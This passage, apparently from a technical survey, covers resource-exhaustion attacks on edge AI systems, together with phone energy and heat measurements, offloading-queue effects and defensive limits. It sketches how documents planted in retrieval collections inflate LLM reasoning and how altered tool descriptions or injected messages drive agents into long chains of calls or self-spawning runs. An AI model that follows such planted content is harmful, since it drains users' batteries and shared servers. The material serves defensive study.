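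Attackers can also plant text in the document collections that an assistant searches. *CODE* (2026) aims to lengthen reasoning in this way without access to the model. Gu and colleagues describe RA-ICA, which raised the number of tokens by up to 13.1 times while leaving the answers intact. The attacker has to get the document into the collection and have the search select it, which is easier with public web pages than with a user's own notes.

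Some reported ratios are less alarming than they look. ReasoningBomb made models write 18,759 tokens on average, 6 to 7 times as many as benign questions did. One of its headline figures, 286.7, is much larger because it is the ratio of the output's length to the length of the attacker's prompt.

The absolute length matters more on a phone. As an illustration, writing 18,759 tokens at 10 tokens a second would take 31 minutes, though a small model might reason for less time on the same prompt or reach a reasoning budget first. The results from OverThink and ReasoningBomb come mainly from much larger models, and Li and colleagues measured delays on a server they built with 16 accelerators. These results support the concern that a planted document can lengthen reasoning, but they can't be used to calculate how much longer it would be on a particular phone.

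### Repeated tool calls

An assistant acting as an agent can call tools, such as a calendar, a search engine or a file reader. It writes a request, reads the result and decides whether to call another tool. Limiting the length of each answer doesn't limit the whole task, because every new call starts another answer.

Gu and colleagues describe *Beyond Max Tokens*, an attack that changes only a tool's text description. The altered descriptions caused agents to make long chains of calls totalling more than 60,000 tokens. The cost per request rose by up to 658 times and energy use by 100 to 560 times, but the agents still completed their tasks. In a second attack, Mobius Injection, one planted message made an agent start further runs of itself, which raised the number of calls by up to 51 times.

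Both sets of measurements come from server systems. A phone's smaller context window might end such a chain earlier, and its agent may have fewer tools. However, on a phone, the delay becomes a problem after far fewer calls. If the model writes 100 tokens and reads 400 tokens of results for each call, a call takes 12 seconds at the speeds used above. Twenty calls then take 4 minutes, not counting the tools' own running time.

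The delay grows faster if the phone discards its stored intermediate results between calls, for instance to free memory for another app. The model then has to reread the whole conversation on every call. Over 20 calls, it reads 105,000 tokens instead of 8,000, and the task takes about 12 minutes.

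## From extra work to drained batteries, heat and missed deadlines

A phone that spends 12 minutes on one task also drains its battery, because energy is power multiplied by time. If a language model draws $P$ watts and writes $w$ tokens a second, writing an answer of $N$ tokens uses

$$E = P \times \frac{N}{w}$$

joules. The ratio $P/w$ is the energy per token.

*MNN-AECS* (Huang, Xue and colleagues, 2025) measured 8.8 watts on a Huawei Mate 40 Pro while a model with 1.5 billion weights wrote 10.2 tokens a second, which is 0.86 joules per token. At that rate, a 100-token answer uses 86 joules, or 0.16% of a 15 watt-hour (54,000-joule) battery, a common size for a phone. A 4,000-token answer takes six and a half minutes and uses 3,440 joules, or 6.4% of the battery, so about sixteen such answers would empty it.

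The software matters as much as the phone. A second program, running the same model on the same phone, generated 21.7 tokens a second at 8.7 watts, using half as much energy per token as the first. Huang and colleagues then changed the second program to use two processor cores instead of four. Its power fell to 6.2 watts, but it lost only 5% of its speed because the processor spends much of its time waiting for memory. With this change, the 4,000-token answer uses 2.2% of the battery, compared with 6.4% with the first program. The answer's amplification factor in tokens is 40 in all three cases.

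Even in ordinary use, twenty conversations used 6% of the battery on a Xiaomi 15 Pro, 16% on a Mate 40 Pro and 25% on an iPhone 12. Dividing the energy by the power shows that the conversations took about 10 minutes on the Xiaomi and 20 to 22 minutes on the other two. Generating text continuously would drain a full iPhone 12 battery in about an hour and a half.

### Larger models and longer prompts

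A larger model fetches more weights from memory for each token, so it usually uses more energy. *Is Your NPU Ready for LLMs?* (Cai, Tian and colleagues, 2026) measured this on recent phones with the screen off, counting only the main chip's energy use. The table gives the results for a Xiaomi 17 running the models on its ordinary processor cores. The last column applies them to the 15 watt-hour battery.

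| Model | Weights | Tokens per second | Energy per token | Battery used by 4,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 | 1 billion | 76.1 | 0.14 J | 1.0% |
| Qwen 2.5 | 1.5 billion | 51.6 | 0.12 J | 0.9% |
| Llama 3.2 | 3 billion | 29.9 | 0.29 J | 2.1% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 3.8 billion | 24.1 | 0.33 J | 2.4% |
| Qwen 2.5 | 7 billion | 12.6 | 0.50 J | 3.7% |

The answers had only 256 tokens and the phones started cool, so a longer answer on a warm phone would probably use more.

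*Sustainability Is Not Linear* (Ehsani, Giamattei and colleagues, 2026) measured the power draw of a whole Samsung Galaxy S25 Ultra and subtracted its idle power. A summary of up to 100 tokens used about 50 joules with Qwen2-0.5B, the smallest of eight models, and more than 300 with Gemma-2-9B, the largest. If the summaries ran to the limit, that is roughly 0.5 and 3 joules per token, including the energy for reading a prompt of about the same length. At 3 joules per token, a 4,000-token answer would use 22% of the phone's 15 watt-hour battery. One model, OLMoE-1B-7B, has about 7 billion weights but uses only some of its experts for each token, and it used about as much energy as ordinary models with 1.5 to 3 billion weights.

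The smallest model on the Samsung therefore used about as much energy per token as the largest on the Xiaomi. Part of the gap comes from counting the whole phone instead of one chip. Software and numerical precision also affect energy use. *T-MAN* (2025) reports between 0.10 and 0.61 joules per token for the same model on the same phone chip, depending on these two factors. A developer who wants to know how much energy a long answer uses has to measure it on the phone in question. Because a phone's battery gauge is coarse, it is more accurate to bypass the battery with a laboratory power monitor, as *Dissecting the Impact of Mobile DVFS Governors on LLM Inference Performance* (2025) did.

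Reading a token uses less energy than writing one, but the difference depends on which processor runs the model. On the Xiaomi 17's ordinary processor, the 7-billion-weight model used 0.11 joules to read a token and 0.50 joules to write one. On the neural processing unit (NPU), the phone's AI accelerator, it used 0.0094 joules to read a token and 0.40 joules to write one.

This matters for an agent that rereads its conversation. If the agent with 20 tool calls described above runs on the ordinary processor, discarding its intermediate results between calls raises the task's energy use from about 1,900 joules to 12,600, or from 3.5% of the battery to 23%. On the NPU, energy use rises only from about 900 joules to 1,800.

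### Heat

Nearly all of this energy becomes heat, and most phones have no fan to remove it. When the chip gets too warm, the operating system lowers its clock frequency, which is called thermal throttling. The chip then does fewer operations per second, so each token in a long answer takes more time to generate.

In *LLM Inference at the Edge*, Tummalapalli, Pal and colleagues (2026) had the 1.5-billion-weight Qwen 2.5 write the same essay 20 times on each of several devices, with one-second pauses between runs. An iPhone 16 Pro reached 40.5 tokens a second at first, averaged 25 from the third run to the sixteenth, and ended at 23.7, 41.5% below its peak. The paper reports the loss within three runs as about 40% in its summary and about 27% in its discussion, but by either figure most of the slowdown came early. The first two runs together took only about 45 seconds.

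A single long answer could therefore slow the phone down while it is still generating that answer. If the iPhone lost speed at the same rate during one 4,000-token answer, the answer would take about 140 seconds instead of 99. A 100-token answer takes 2.5 seconds, so the longer answer would have 40 times as many tokens but take about 56 times as long.

A Samsung Galaxy S24 Ultra settled about 15% below its peak of 12.2 tokens a second, and its last run was 22% below the peak. This doesn't show that the Samsung handles heat better, because Tummalapalli and colleagues used settings that kept it cooler and tested only one phone of each kind. They chose the settings, which included a dark screen and a slower way of processing the prompt, after earlier runs without them throttled the phone more.

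A Raspberry Pi 5 with a Hailo-10H add-on accelerator held a steady 6.9 tokens a second through all the runs. The paper reports an average of 1.87 watts for the whole system, but this figure is doubtful because the paper also lists about 3.5 watts for the same system when idle, and a system should not draw less power when working than when idle. If the true average was at least 3.5 watts, each token used at least 0.51 joules, nearly twice the reported 0.27.

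Throttling lowers power as well as speed, so it doesn't necessarily waste energy. In phone tests by Wang and colleagues, an unmodified image classifier drew 9.3 watts during its first ten passes through the test pictures and 6.3 watts afterwards, probably because of throttling. If speed falls to 58.5% of its peak, as on the iPhone, the energy per token rises only if power stays above 58.5% of its earlier level. A chip can run at a lower voltage when its clock is slower, which often cuts its power by more than its speed. But the screen draws the same power throughout, so it uses more energy the longer the user waits.

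A phone can also become too hot to hold comfortably, a limit that *EnerInfer* (Zou, Liu and colleagues, 2026) sets at 42 °C on the back of the phone. With the NPU and memory at full speed, the back can pass 42 °C in 100 seconds and 45 °C in 200. In a test that started at 37 °C, the phone generated 690 tokens in 40 seconds before reaching the limit. At lower frequencies, it ran for 165 seconds and generated 1,784 tokens. A controller that also predicted the temperature raised the total by 28%, to about 2,280 tokens.

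The lower frequencies reduced the speed from about 17 tokens a second to 11. People read about five tokens a second, so the change doesn't slow down someone who reads an answer as it appears. But with hidden reasoning, the user has to wait for all the reasoning tokens before the answer starts, and the lower speed makes that wait more than 50% longer.

### Sensors that sleep

Many battery-powered sensors sleep almost all the time. They wake up, take a reading, run a small model, perhaps send a result and go back to sleep. The share of time a device spends awake is its duty cycle. If it draws $P_s$ watts asleep and wakes $r$ times a day, using $E_w$ extra joules each time, its daily energy use is

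$$E_{\text{day}} = 86{,}400\,P_s + r E_w$$

Suppose a sensor has a 10,000-joule battery and draws 50 microwatts asleep and 100 milliwatts awake. Every ten minutes it wakes for two seconds, which uses 0.2 joules, and runs its model for half a second of that time.

| Condition | Energy per day | Battery life |
|---|---|---|
| Normal operation | 33 J | 302 days |
| One model run takes ten times as long | 33.6 J on that day | 20 minutes shorter |
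| Every model run takes ten times as long | 98 J | 102 days |
| Ten times as many wake-ups of normal length | 292 J | 34 days |
| The sensor never sleeps | 8,640 J | 28 hours |

One slow run hardly matters, because it only delays the sensor's return to sleep by a few seconds. Even if the model takes 10 times as long on every run, the energy per wake-up rises only to 3.25 times its usual level, because the model normally accounts for a quarter of that energy. An extra wake-up also uses energy for starting up, reading the sensor and sending the result.

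Published measurements do not always show this split. *Benchmarking Energy and Latency in TinyML* (2025) points out that a standard benchmark for tiny devices attributes all the measured energy to the model's run, although the measurement also includes work before and after it. A manufacturer needs separate figures for the run and the surrounding work to tell whether slow runs or frequent wake-ups are the greater risk.

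The sleep deprivation attack described earlier exploits wake-ups without involving a model. *Are Home Security Systems Reliable?* (2023) describes a version that uses radio signals against home-security sensors. One door sensor in that study normally wakes only every 12 hours, every 71 minutes to send a battery report, and whenever someone uses the door. Its battery is sized for that schedule, so regular extra wake-ups shorten the battery's life even if each one is brief.

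The content of an input can have a similar effect when a small, always-on detector decides whether to wake the rest of the device. A branch swaying in front of a motion sensor may trigger it all day. Each false alarm uses the energy of a full wake-up, even if the main model then stops at its first exit.

A device without a battery has almost no energy in reserve. *TinyML for On-Device and Edge Analytics in Wireless Networks* (2026) describes a scheme in which an edge server estimates how much stored energy each device should keep, and a low-power radio on the device schedules its sleep accordingly. If false alarms used up the energy, the device would have to sleep longer and might miss a real event.

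### From a slow stage to a late result

Deadlines depend on the delay through the whole system, and a costly input often slows only one stage. Gu and colleagues use a simple model in which the stages run one after another. Suppose the system normally takes a time $T$, and one stage accounts for a share $f$ of it. That stage takes $fT$ and the others take $(1-f)T$. If the input multiplies the time of that stage by $A$, the new total is

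$$(1-f)T + AfT = T\,[1 + f(A-1)]$$

The whole system therefore slows by a factor of $1 + f(A-1)$. It misses a deadline $D$ only when

$$A > 1 + \frac{D/T - 1}{f}$$

Suppose a camera normally takes 20 milliseconds to process a frame and has a deadline of 33 milliseconds. If one stage, such as the tracker, takes 4 of those 20 milliseconds, it can slow down to 17 milliseconds, or 4.25 times its normal time, before the frame misses the deadline. A fivefold slowdown of that stage would bring the total to 36 milliseconds, which is too late.

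| Normal time | Deadline | Share of the slowed stage | Deadline missed when $A$ exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 ms | 33 ms | 20% | 4.25 |
| 20 ms | 33 ms | 50% | 2.3 |
| 30 ms | 33 ms | 20% | 1.5 |
| 20 ms | 100 ms | 20% | 21 |

The formula also explains why SlowTrack's reported average slowdown was 453.8 times for the tracking stage but only 28.4 times for the whole pipeline, if tracking normally took about 6% of the pipeline's running time.

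Delays in real systems can be shorter or longer than the model predicts. A stage that runs in parallel with a longer one can slow down without delaying the result until it becomes the longer of the two. Heat adds delay because it slows every stage on the chip. If each stage of the example camera took 15% longer, the normal time would be 23 milliseconds, and slowing the tracker by a factor of 3.2 would be enough to miss the deadline. If the camera lost as much speed as the iPhone did, it would need 34 milliseconds and miss every deadline, even on inputs that require no extra computation.

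### The same factor in different systems

Whether a slowdown causes missed deadlines depends on how much spare time the system has, as Gu and colleagues' Groundswell attack on object detectors shows. The detector normally took 15.2 milliseconds per frame on a desktop graphics card. The strongest version of the attack raised that to 41.4 milliseconds, past the 30-millisecond budget its designers had chosen for a self-driving car, but the detector then found only 18% of the objects it had found before. With a less conspicuous version, the detector still found 64% of them and took 24 milliseconds, 1.6 times as long as normal. That would meet the 30-millisecond budget, but with a 20-millisecond budget every frame would be late.

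A ceiling on computation can ensure that a device meets its deadline for any input. Suppose the slowed stage in the example camera is the four-exit network described earlier, which normally stops at its first exit, and that its running time is proportional to its operations. Reaching the last exit takes four times as long as reaching the first, so the camera needs at most 32 milliseconds and no input can make it miss its deadline. Adding a fifth block of the same size would raise the maximum to 36 milliseconds, and the camera could then miss its deadline.

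Timeouts and buffer limits stop a delay from growing by dropping some of the work. Gu and colleagues describe AESOP, an attack on a system of several linked models. Batching, bounded buffers and confidence thresholds did not neutralise it. The operator had to choose between a collapse in the number of inputs processed and discarding 96.7% of the data. Such a system can look healthy if the operator measures only response times, so the operator also has to count dropped inputs.

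Delays can also accumulate across inputs. If the example camera takes 36 milliseconds to process each frame and a new one arrives every 33, it falls another 3 milliseconds behind with every frame. After ten seconds, it is about 0.9 seconds behind. When the slow frames stop, it catches up by 13 milliseconds per frame and clears the backlog in another 2.3 seconds. A camera that always skips to the newest frame avoids this backlog but processes fewer frames. On a shared machine, such a backlog also delays other users.

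The harm from a late result depends on what the device does in the meantime. A shop camera that reports a visitor half a second late is still useful. A vehicle that keeps driving on its last result may hit something, while one that stops when results are late avoids the collision but can't move until the delay ends. Gu and colleagues recommend reporting the longest run of consecutive misses as well as the overall miss rate. At 50 kilometres an hour, a car travels about half a metre during one missed 33-millisecond frame and about 14 metres during thirty in a row.

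## Offloading and shared edge servers

The two models in the shop camera example could also run on separate machines, with the small one on the camera and the large one on an edge server or in the cloud. This arrangement is common because it lets many devices share one large model. Each device's confidence score then also determines whether the device sends an input to the shared machine.

An attacker who lowers the scores adds work to the server without sending extra requests. DeepSloth tested this attack on a network split between a device and the cloud, but the experiment left out the queue at the server, where the delay can grow much faster than the work.

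### How a few slow requests delay everyone

Suppose a server handles one request at a time, in order of arrival, and requests arrive at random at an average rate of $\lambda$ per second. If $S$ is the time a request takes once it reaches the front, the server is busy for a share $\rho = \lambda E[S]$ of the time. The mean wait in the queue is

$$W = \frac{\lambda E[S^2]}{2(1-\rho)}$$

where $E[S^2]$ is the mean of the squared times. The square appears because a long request does harm in two ways. Another client is more likely to arrive while it is running, and that client then has longer to wait for it to finish. The term $1-\rho$ is the server's spare time, which it needs to clear any queue that has built up.

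The table shows the formula's results for a server that receives 5 requests a second. Each request normally takes 0.1 seconds. In the second row, 2% of requests take 2 seconds, and in the third, the server stops these slow requests after 0.3 seconds.

| Requests | Mean time per request | Share of time busy | Mean wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| All take 0.1 s | 0.100 s | 50% | 0.05 s |
| 2% take 2 s | 0.138 s | 69% | 0.72 s |
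| The same 2%, capped at 0.3 s | 0.104 s | 52% | 0.06 s |

The slow requests add 38% to the server's work but make the average wait more than 14 times as long. If they made up about 5.3% of the traffic, the server would be busy all the time and the queue would keep growing.

The cap removes nearly all of the extra waiting, although capped requests still take three times as long as normal ones and return only a partial answer or a fallback. The cap works just as well on requests that are unintentionally slow.

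### GateDrain

In *GateDrain*, Gu, Singh-Smith and colleagues (2026) studied how an attacker who manipulates the confidence score affects other users. They used EdgeBoost, a published system that pairs a small image classifier with a large one. The small model ran on a Jetson Orin Nano and took 1.30 milliseconds per image, while the large one ran on an NVIDIA A100 in the cloud and took 27.4 milliseconds. The gate offloads an image to the large model if the small model's two highest probabilities differ by less than 0.72.

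On ordinary pictures, the device offloads 46% and the combined system is right 89.8% of the time, compared with 90.8% if every picture went to the cloud.

The attack makes small changes to an image that narrow the gap between the top two answers. When the attacker had full knowledge of the small model, the attack raised the share of offloaded images from 46.3% to 99.9%, multiplying cloud requests by 2.16. It worked equally well on gates that use the highest probability or the entropy.

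Weaker attackers also increased offloading. Images prepared on a substitute model raised it to 69.4%. An attacker who could observe only whether each image was offloaded raised it to 88.5%, using at most 31 observations per image. Response times might reveal whether an image was offloaded, since the cloud model takes about twenty times as long as the local one, but Gu and colleagues did not test that over a real network. Adding a single precomputed change to every image raised offloading to 78.75%.

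An attacker who is free to choose the images doesn't need to alter any. Nearly half of the ordinary test images already go to the cloud, so the attacker can use those. Making the gate harder to fool wouldn't prevent this.

The attack reduced the small model's accuracy from 73.1% to 28.8%. Users would see a much smaller drop because the cloud model answers almost every attacked image. On the same images, the accuracy of a separately trained cloud model fell from 90.6% to 82.4%.

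### From twice the requests to ten times the delay

GateDrain estimated the effect on other users by simulating the cloud queue with service times it had measured on the A100. The simulated server handled one image at a time and had room for 64, including the one in progress. Fifty clients, half of them attackers, each sent one image a second. The simulation left out network delays.

Without an attack, the clients offload about 23 images a second and the server can process 36.5, so it is busy 63% of the time. When the 25 attackers offload everything, the other clients behave as before, so total demand rises by a factor of 1.59. This brings it to 36.5 images a second, the server's full capacity.

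The next table shows the 99th-percentile delay for the legitimate offloaded images that the server accepted. The result depends on how the requests arrive.

| Arrival pattern | Normal | Under attack | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 166 ms | 1,737 ms | 10.46 times |
| Regular, all clients at the same moment | 757 ms | 1,712 ms | 2.26 times |
| Regular, each client at its own moment | 133 ms | 1,702 ms | 12.8 times |
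| Four at a time from each client | 302 ms | 1,643 ms | 5.44 times |

The delay under attack is nearly the same in every row, close to the 1,754 milliseconds needed to process a full queue of 64 images at 27.4 milliseconds each. The increase varies mainly because the normal delay varies. The normal delay is longer when all clients send their images at the same moment, because they have to wait for one another even without an attacker.

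The factor also varies with queue length, ranging from 5.16 to 20.30 in tests with queue sizes of 32, 64 and 128. A shorter queue limits the delay but makes the server refuse requests sooner.

All these figures assume a server already near capacity when the attack starts. At 40 requests a second instead of 50, the same attack multiplied the 99th-percentile delay by 2.66, and at 30 by only 1.60. At 30, the server could process every image even if clients offloaded all of them. At 60, it refused about 16.5% of legitimate offloads, which delay measurements alone would not show.

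The attack also requires many compromised clients. The delay was 834 milliseconds when 40% of clients attacked instead of 50%. Half the clients might behave this way on a factory network where every camera runs the same tampered software, but one compromised camera among fifty would add little delay. Fog could have a similar effect by lowering the confidence scores of many outdoor cameras at once.

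Legitimate clients keep one advantage. They still answer more than half of their images locally, and the queue does not delay those at all.

### Bounded Escalation

GateDrain proposes a defence called Bounded Escalation, which limits how many offloaded requests the server accepts from each client and, optionally, from each group of clients. When the server refuses a request, the device uses the answer it already has from its small model. The defence doesn't try to recognise attacked images. Filtering the images before the gate failed against attackers who knew about the filter.

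The defence combines several controls:

- Each client has a token bucket. These tokens are request allowances and have nothing to do with the text tokens of a language model. Every accepted offload uses one. The bucket holds at most 5 and refills at 0.69 a second, so a client can have at most 5 + 0.69 × 60 ≈ 46 offloads accepted in a minute. A normal client needs about 28.
- The server reserves capacity for clients that have logged in. It accepts requests from other clients only while fewer than 32 of its 64 places are occupied.
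- Logged-in clients have priority. Their requests go ahead of all others in the queue, but the server doesn't interrupt a request it has already started.
- An optional global bucket limits all clients without a login together. It holds 20 allowances and refills at 14.95 a second.

The global bucket is there because an attacker can pretend to be many clients. In the main test, 25 attackers used 250 identities, each offloading an image once every ten seconds. Each identity stayed far below the individual limit, but together the identities sent 25 offloads a second. About half of the 25 legitimate clients had a login.

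| Defence | Delay, logged-in clients | Delay, all legitimate clients | Legitimate offloads refused, no login |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,738 ms | 1,738 ms | 0.8% |
| Client buckets only | 1,730 ms | 1,729 ms | 1.8% |
| Reserved capacity only | 886 ms | 878 ms | 1.9% |
| Priority only | 77 ms | 5,262 ms | 0.8% |
| All three | 77 ms | 1,600 ms | 2.8% |
| All three and the global bucket | 72 ms | 85 ms | 52.1% |

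The delays are again 99th percentiles for accepted requests. Priority alone protects clients with a login, but makes clients without one wait longer than they would with no defence. Only the global bucket shortens the queue for both groups, and it does so by refusing half of the legitimate offloads from clients without a login.

That share follows from the offload rates. The 13 legitimate clients without a login offload about 6 images a second and the attackers 25, for a total of 31. The bucket accepts 14.95 of these, or 48%, regardless of who sent them. Doubling the attack to 50 offloads a second would raise the refused share to about 73%.

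A refused client still gets an answer, but a less accurate one. Gu and colleagues estimate that accuracy across all legitimate clients falls from 89.7% to 85.5%. Nearly all of the loss is among clients without a login, so their accuracy would fall by about 8 percentage points.

Loosening the global limit to 32 allowances a second cuts refusals of these legitimate offloads to about 3%, but the delay for legitimate clients as a whole returns to 1,549 milliseconds. At 14.95 a second, a global bucket with an ordinary first-come, first-served queue gives similar results to the full set of controls, which suggests that a simple limit provides most of the benefit. The other controls matter when the limit is loose. At 32 a second, they keep the delay for logged-in clients at 76 milliseconds, compared with 1,623 for the simple version.

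Even without an attack, the controls make the server refuse some offloads, but only about 1.2%. They suit a site where the operator owns the devices and can give each one a login. A public service with many anonymous users would have a much larger share of offloads refused. The controls also depend on attackers having no valid login, which is doubtful if someone can take over the cameras.

### Sharing a language model

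A small server in an office or home can run a language model for several phones or computers. Older serving software processed requests in fixed batches, so a short answer had to wait for the longest one in its batch. Modern programs such as vLLM use continuous batching, which generates one more token of every active answer at each step. When an answer ends, a waiting request takes its place immediately.

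This considerably protects other users from long answers, as Wang, Fan and colleagues (2026) found in *Rethinking Latency Denial-of-Service*. They ran a model with 8 billion weights on a 48-gigabyte graphics card. The model could write up to 16 answers at once. Even when 50 to 75% of requests came from an attack that produces very long answers, other users waited only 3 to 5.7% longer for their first token. Each later token took about 7% longer, because all the answers share the same memory connection.

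An attack that makes an answer ten times as long may therefore hardly affect anyone but its sender. Wang and colleagues derive this result for a server that has enough free memory and uses less than $1 - 1/B$ of its capacity, where $B$ is the number of answers it can generate at once. That limit is 94% for a server that can generate 16 answers at once and 75% for a small one that can generate only four. A server that handles one request at a time lacks this protection, and the queueing formula applies in full.

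Memory is the weak point. The server keeps the stored intermediate results of all active conversations in one shared area, the key-value cache. The number of bytes per token is

$$2 \times \text{layers} \times \text{heads} \times \text{head size} \times \text{bytes per number}$$

where the heads are the parts of each layer that store results and the 2 stands for a key and a value. Suppose a model has 32 layers and 8 such heads of size 128, and stores each number in 2 bytes. It then needs 131,072 bytes per token. If an edge server has 4 gigabytes left after loading the model, it can store about 30,500 tokens. That is enough for 60 conversations of 500 tokens but only three of 8,000.

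When the cache is nearly full, the next request in the queue may need more memory than is free. If the server starts requests strictly in order of arrival, every request behind it also has to wait, including short ones that would fit. If the answers in progress outgrow the cache, the server has to pause one and later reload or recompute its stored results, which takes time away from the others.

Wang and colleagues used vLLM on data-centre hardware to test an attack that deliberately keeps the cache full. Other users waited up to 75 to 742 times as long as normal for their first token, in some cases tens of seconds. The attacker needed only ordinary access and could estimate how full the cache was from the pace at which tokens arrived. A small edge server has less memory to fill, so an attacker would probably need fewer requests, and a few employees summarising long documents could fill it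 by accident.

### Servers without a login

An attacker must first be able to reach the server. Ollama, a popular program for running language models at home or in an office, accepts connections only from its own computer by default. But changing one setting opens it to the internet, according to *Silent Brothers*, a report by SentinelLABS, a security company's research group. Ollama's local interface doesn't require a login, so anyone who finds an open server can use its models.

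Estimates of how many servers are open vary widely with the method:

- *Unveiling the Landscape of LLM Deployment in the Wild* (2025) found 320,102 public services running 15 different programs, and unauthenticated access to critical operations was common.
- SentinelLABS and the scanning company Censys counted 175,108 Ollama servers over 293 days. More than a third of them appeared only once, and a core of 23,000 produced most of the observations.
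- On a single day in September 2025, Censys' *Ollama Drama* (2025) found Ollama on 21,100 machines. About half of these looked like decoys set up by security researchers. Of the remaining 10,600, about 1,500 answered a test question.
- A scan by the security company Rapid7 on November 10, 2026 found 7,675 open Ollama servers, as Cornelißen (2026), in *Offene Ollama-Server tragen oft fremde Spuren*, reports.

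These numbers can't be combined into a trend because they depend heavily on the search tool. insecurestack's *EU's exposed AI infrastructure* reports that a query found 1,139 Ollama servers, and the same query found more than 25,000 seven months later, in April 2026, partly because the search engine had become better at recognising them. For AI tools in general, counts from a single company rose. Censys (2026) found 43 kinds of AI tool at over 294,000 internet addresses, up from about 183,000 in October 2025.

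It is also unclear how many of these machines are edge servers. SentinelLABS classified 56% of the Ollama servers as on fixed-line telecom networks, which include home connections, but only 32% as telecom or residential under a different grouping. Many of the others run on rented cloud capacity. *Revisiting and Expanding the IPv6 Periphery* (2026) examined devices at the edge of networks, mostly routers and gateways, and confirmed only one open Ollama server.

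Strangers find open servers quickly. *What we learned running an LLM Honeypot network* (Lenhard, 2026) describes 14 decoys that a fraud-detection company put online. The first malicious request came within five hours, and in four weeks the decoys received 426,832 requests, or about one every 80 seconds for each decoy. But roughly three quarters of the requests only collected information, such as the list of models, and requests for a model to write something came from only about 6% of the addresses.

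Most of this traffic would therefore put little load on a real server, but a single long answer can matter more. The Raspberry Pi with an accelerator described earlier generates 6.9 tokens a second, so a stranger's 4,000-token answer would take almost ten minutes. If the device handles one request at a time, its owner would have to wait for that answer to finish. Some intruders also want the hardware for other purposes. Akamai found malware on its decoy that could install a cryptocurrency miner, which would use the processor continuously whatever the model was doing.

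In the Rapid7 scan, 54.8% of the open servers had signs of outside access in their model lists, mostly entries that strangers had created or downloaded. Rapid7 sent no requests to the models, so the scan doesn't show how much computing time strangers used. The scan also found that 79% of the servers listed at least one model that runs in Ollama's cloud. If such a server was signed in to its owner's account, strangers could use up the owner's cloud allowance as well.

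Some owners may expose a server by accident. Cornelißen points out that Ollama's example for Docker, a program that runs software in isolated containers, makes the server reachable from other machines. ufw, a common Linux firewall tool, doesn't block this because Docker's traffic bypasses it. The owner has to bind the port to the local computer in Docker's settings and, for remote access, use a private network or a proxy with a login.

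### Faults in the serving software

A programming error can allow a request to stop a server, even when the model does no unusual work. Official vulnerability records describe several recent cases in vLLM and Ollama.

The closest example to an input that uses excessive resources is a flaw in vLLM, listed in the US National Vulnerability Database (NVD) as *CVE-2026-34756*. A client can ask for several alternative answers to one prompt, and affected versions set no maximum. Asking for an enormous number makes the server create millions of copies of the request and run out of memory. This happens before the request reaches the scheduler, so limits inside the scheduler can't prevent it. The flaw affected versions from 0.1.0 until 0.19.0 fixed it, according to the open-source database OSV's entry for *CVE-2026-34756*.

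Another vLLM fault let any logged-in user cause a denial of service through chat requests or requests to split text into tokens, according to OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2012* (2026). The server let callers change an option that they should not have been able to change.

Two records from July 2026 concern how Ollama handles model files. MITRE's *Ollama Remote Denial of Service via Attacker-Controlled Allocation in GGUF Metadata Parser* (2026) describes a crafted file that makes the program reserve too much memory and crash. The other flaw is that Ollama doesn't properly check data during a download. *CVE-2026-15685* (2026), from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, INCIBE, rates its severity 7.5 out of 10 and notes that an attacker needs no login.

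Updating the software removes faults like these once a fix is available, but it doesn't shorten long answers or free space in a full cache. Before the update, an operating-system memory limit on the model server can at least keep a crash from stopping other programs on the same machine.

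## Setting hard limits on requests and on devices

A memory limit on a model server works even if nobody knows which request caused the problem. Operators can similarly limit tokens, tool calls or seconds, using software outside the model that counts them and ends the work at the limit. As Gu and colleagues point out, an attacker can't evade such a limit by making an input look harmless, because the limit applies to every input. But it also stops legitimate requests that are unusually long or hard.

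Setting the limits takes five steps:

1. List every count that makes a request cost more, such as the blocks a network runs, the tokens it reads and writes, or the tools it calls.
2. Measure each count on benign inputs, with the same model, settings and device as the finished product.
3. Set a limit for each count, and have the software check it before the expensive step.
4. Choose a fallback for requests that reach the limit.
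5. Record how often requests reach each limit and what they lose when they do.

A limit has to be high enough for the normal requests the developer has measured, and low enough for the battery and the deadline. If 99% of an app's normal answers have at most 350 tokens, a limit of 400 cuts off at most 1% of them. If the deadline leaves time for only 200 tokens, no limit meets both requirements, and the developer needs a faster model, shorter answers or another machine.

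The developer also needs to test the fallback, because an attacker can trigger it deliberately. A device that sends every over-limit request to an edge server only moves the load there. The developer has to work out what happens if all requests use the fallback at once.

### Where each limit applies

| Quantity | When to check it | Possible fallback | What the limit leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
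| Network depth | Before each further block | Answer from the latest exit | Number of inputs |
| Input size | Before the model starts reading | Request for a shorter input | Length of the answer |
| Output tokens | Before each new token | Partial answer, marked as incomplete | Number of requests |
| Reasoning tokens | Before each new reasoning token | Start of the answer | Length of the answer |
| Tool calls | Before each call | Answer from the results so far | Tokens written per call |
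| Elapsed time | Between steps | Latest usable result | Length of a single step |

A multi-exit network has a maximum depth, but an operator can lower it. If the four-exit network described earlier must stop no later than its third exit, the most computation an input can trigger falls from 100% to 75% of the network's operations. The hardest images then get less accurate answers.

Input size is easy to check, provided the software measures what the model will process. Text needs a limit on the number of tokens rather than characters, images on their size after any rescaling, and videos on the number of frames.

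A limit on output tokens also limits the work of writing them, unlike a cap on the boxes that a detector returns.

Reasoning needs its own token limit, because if hidden reasoning and the visible answer share one limit, the model can use every token before it starts to answer. A user of the serving program vLLM reports such a case in a forum post, *thinking_token_budget silently ignored*. A model with 9 billion weights was extracting data from images of ordinary documents, with no attacker involved. Pages full of data led it into long reasoning loops, which used up all the output tokens before it produced any of the data. With a total limit of 400 tokens and a reasoning limit of 250, at least 150 tokens would have remained for the answer.

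A limit on elapsed time covers slowdowns that the count limits miss, such as those caused by a hot chip. Gu and colleagues cite the Ultralytics detection software, which skips the remaining images in a batch once a time limit has passed, so the program finishes on time but some images get no result.

### An energy budget for a phone

Suppose a phone generates 10 tokens a second at 5 watts, and an app stops every answer at 400 tokens. The longest answer takes 40 seconds and uses 5 × 40 = 200 joules. If the developer limits the feature to 2% of a 54,000-joule battery each day, it can use 1,080 joules, enough for five full-length answers.

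Long prompts reduce that number. Reading a 2,000-token prompt at 200 tokens a second takes another 10 seconds and, at the same power, uses another 50 joules, so the budget then covers four requests.

Most answers are shorter than the limit. If a typical answer has 100 tokens and uses 50 joules, the same 1,080-joule budget covers 21 of them, not counting the prompts. A daily limit of five requests would therefore stop an ordinary user who had used less than a quarter of the budget. A limit of 21 requests would let full-length answers use 4,200 joules, or 7.8% of the battery. Limiting joules avoids both problems. An app that can't measure energy can limit generated tokens instead, and on this phone the budget corresponds to 2,160 of them.

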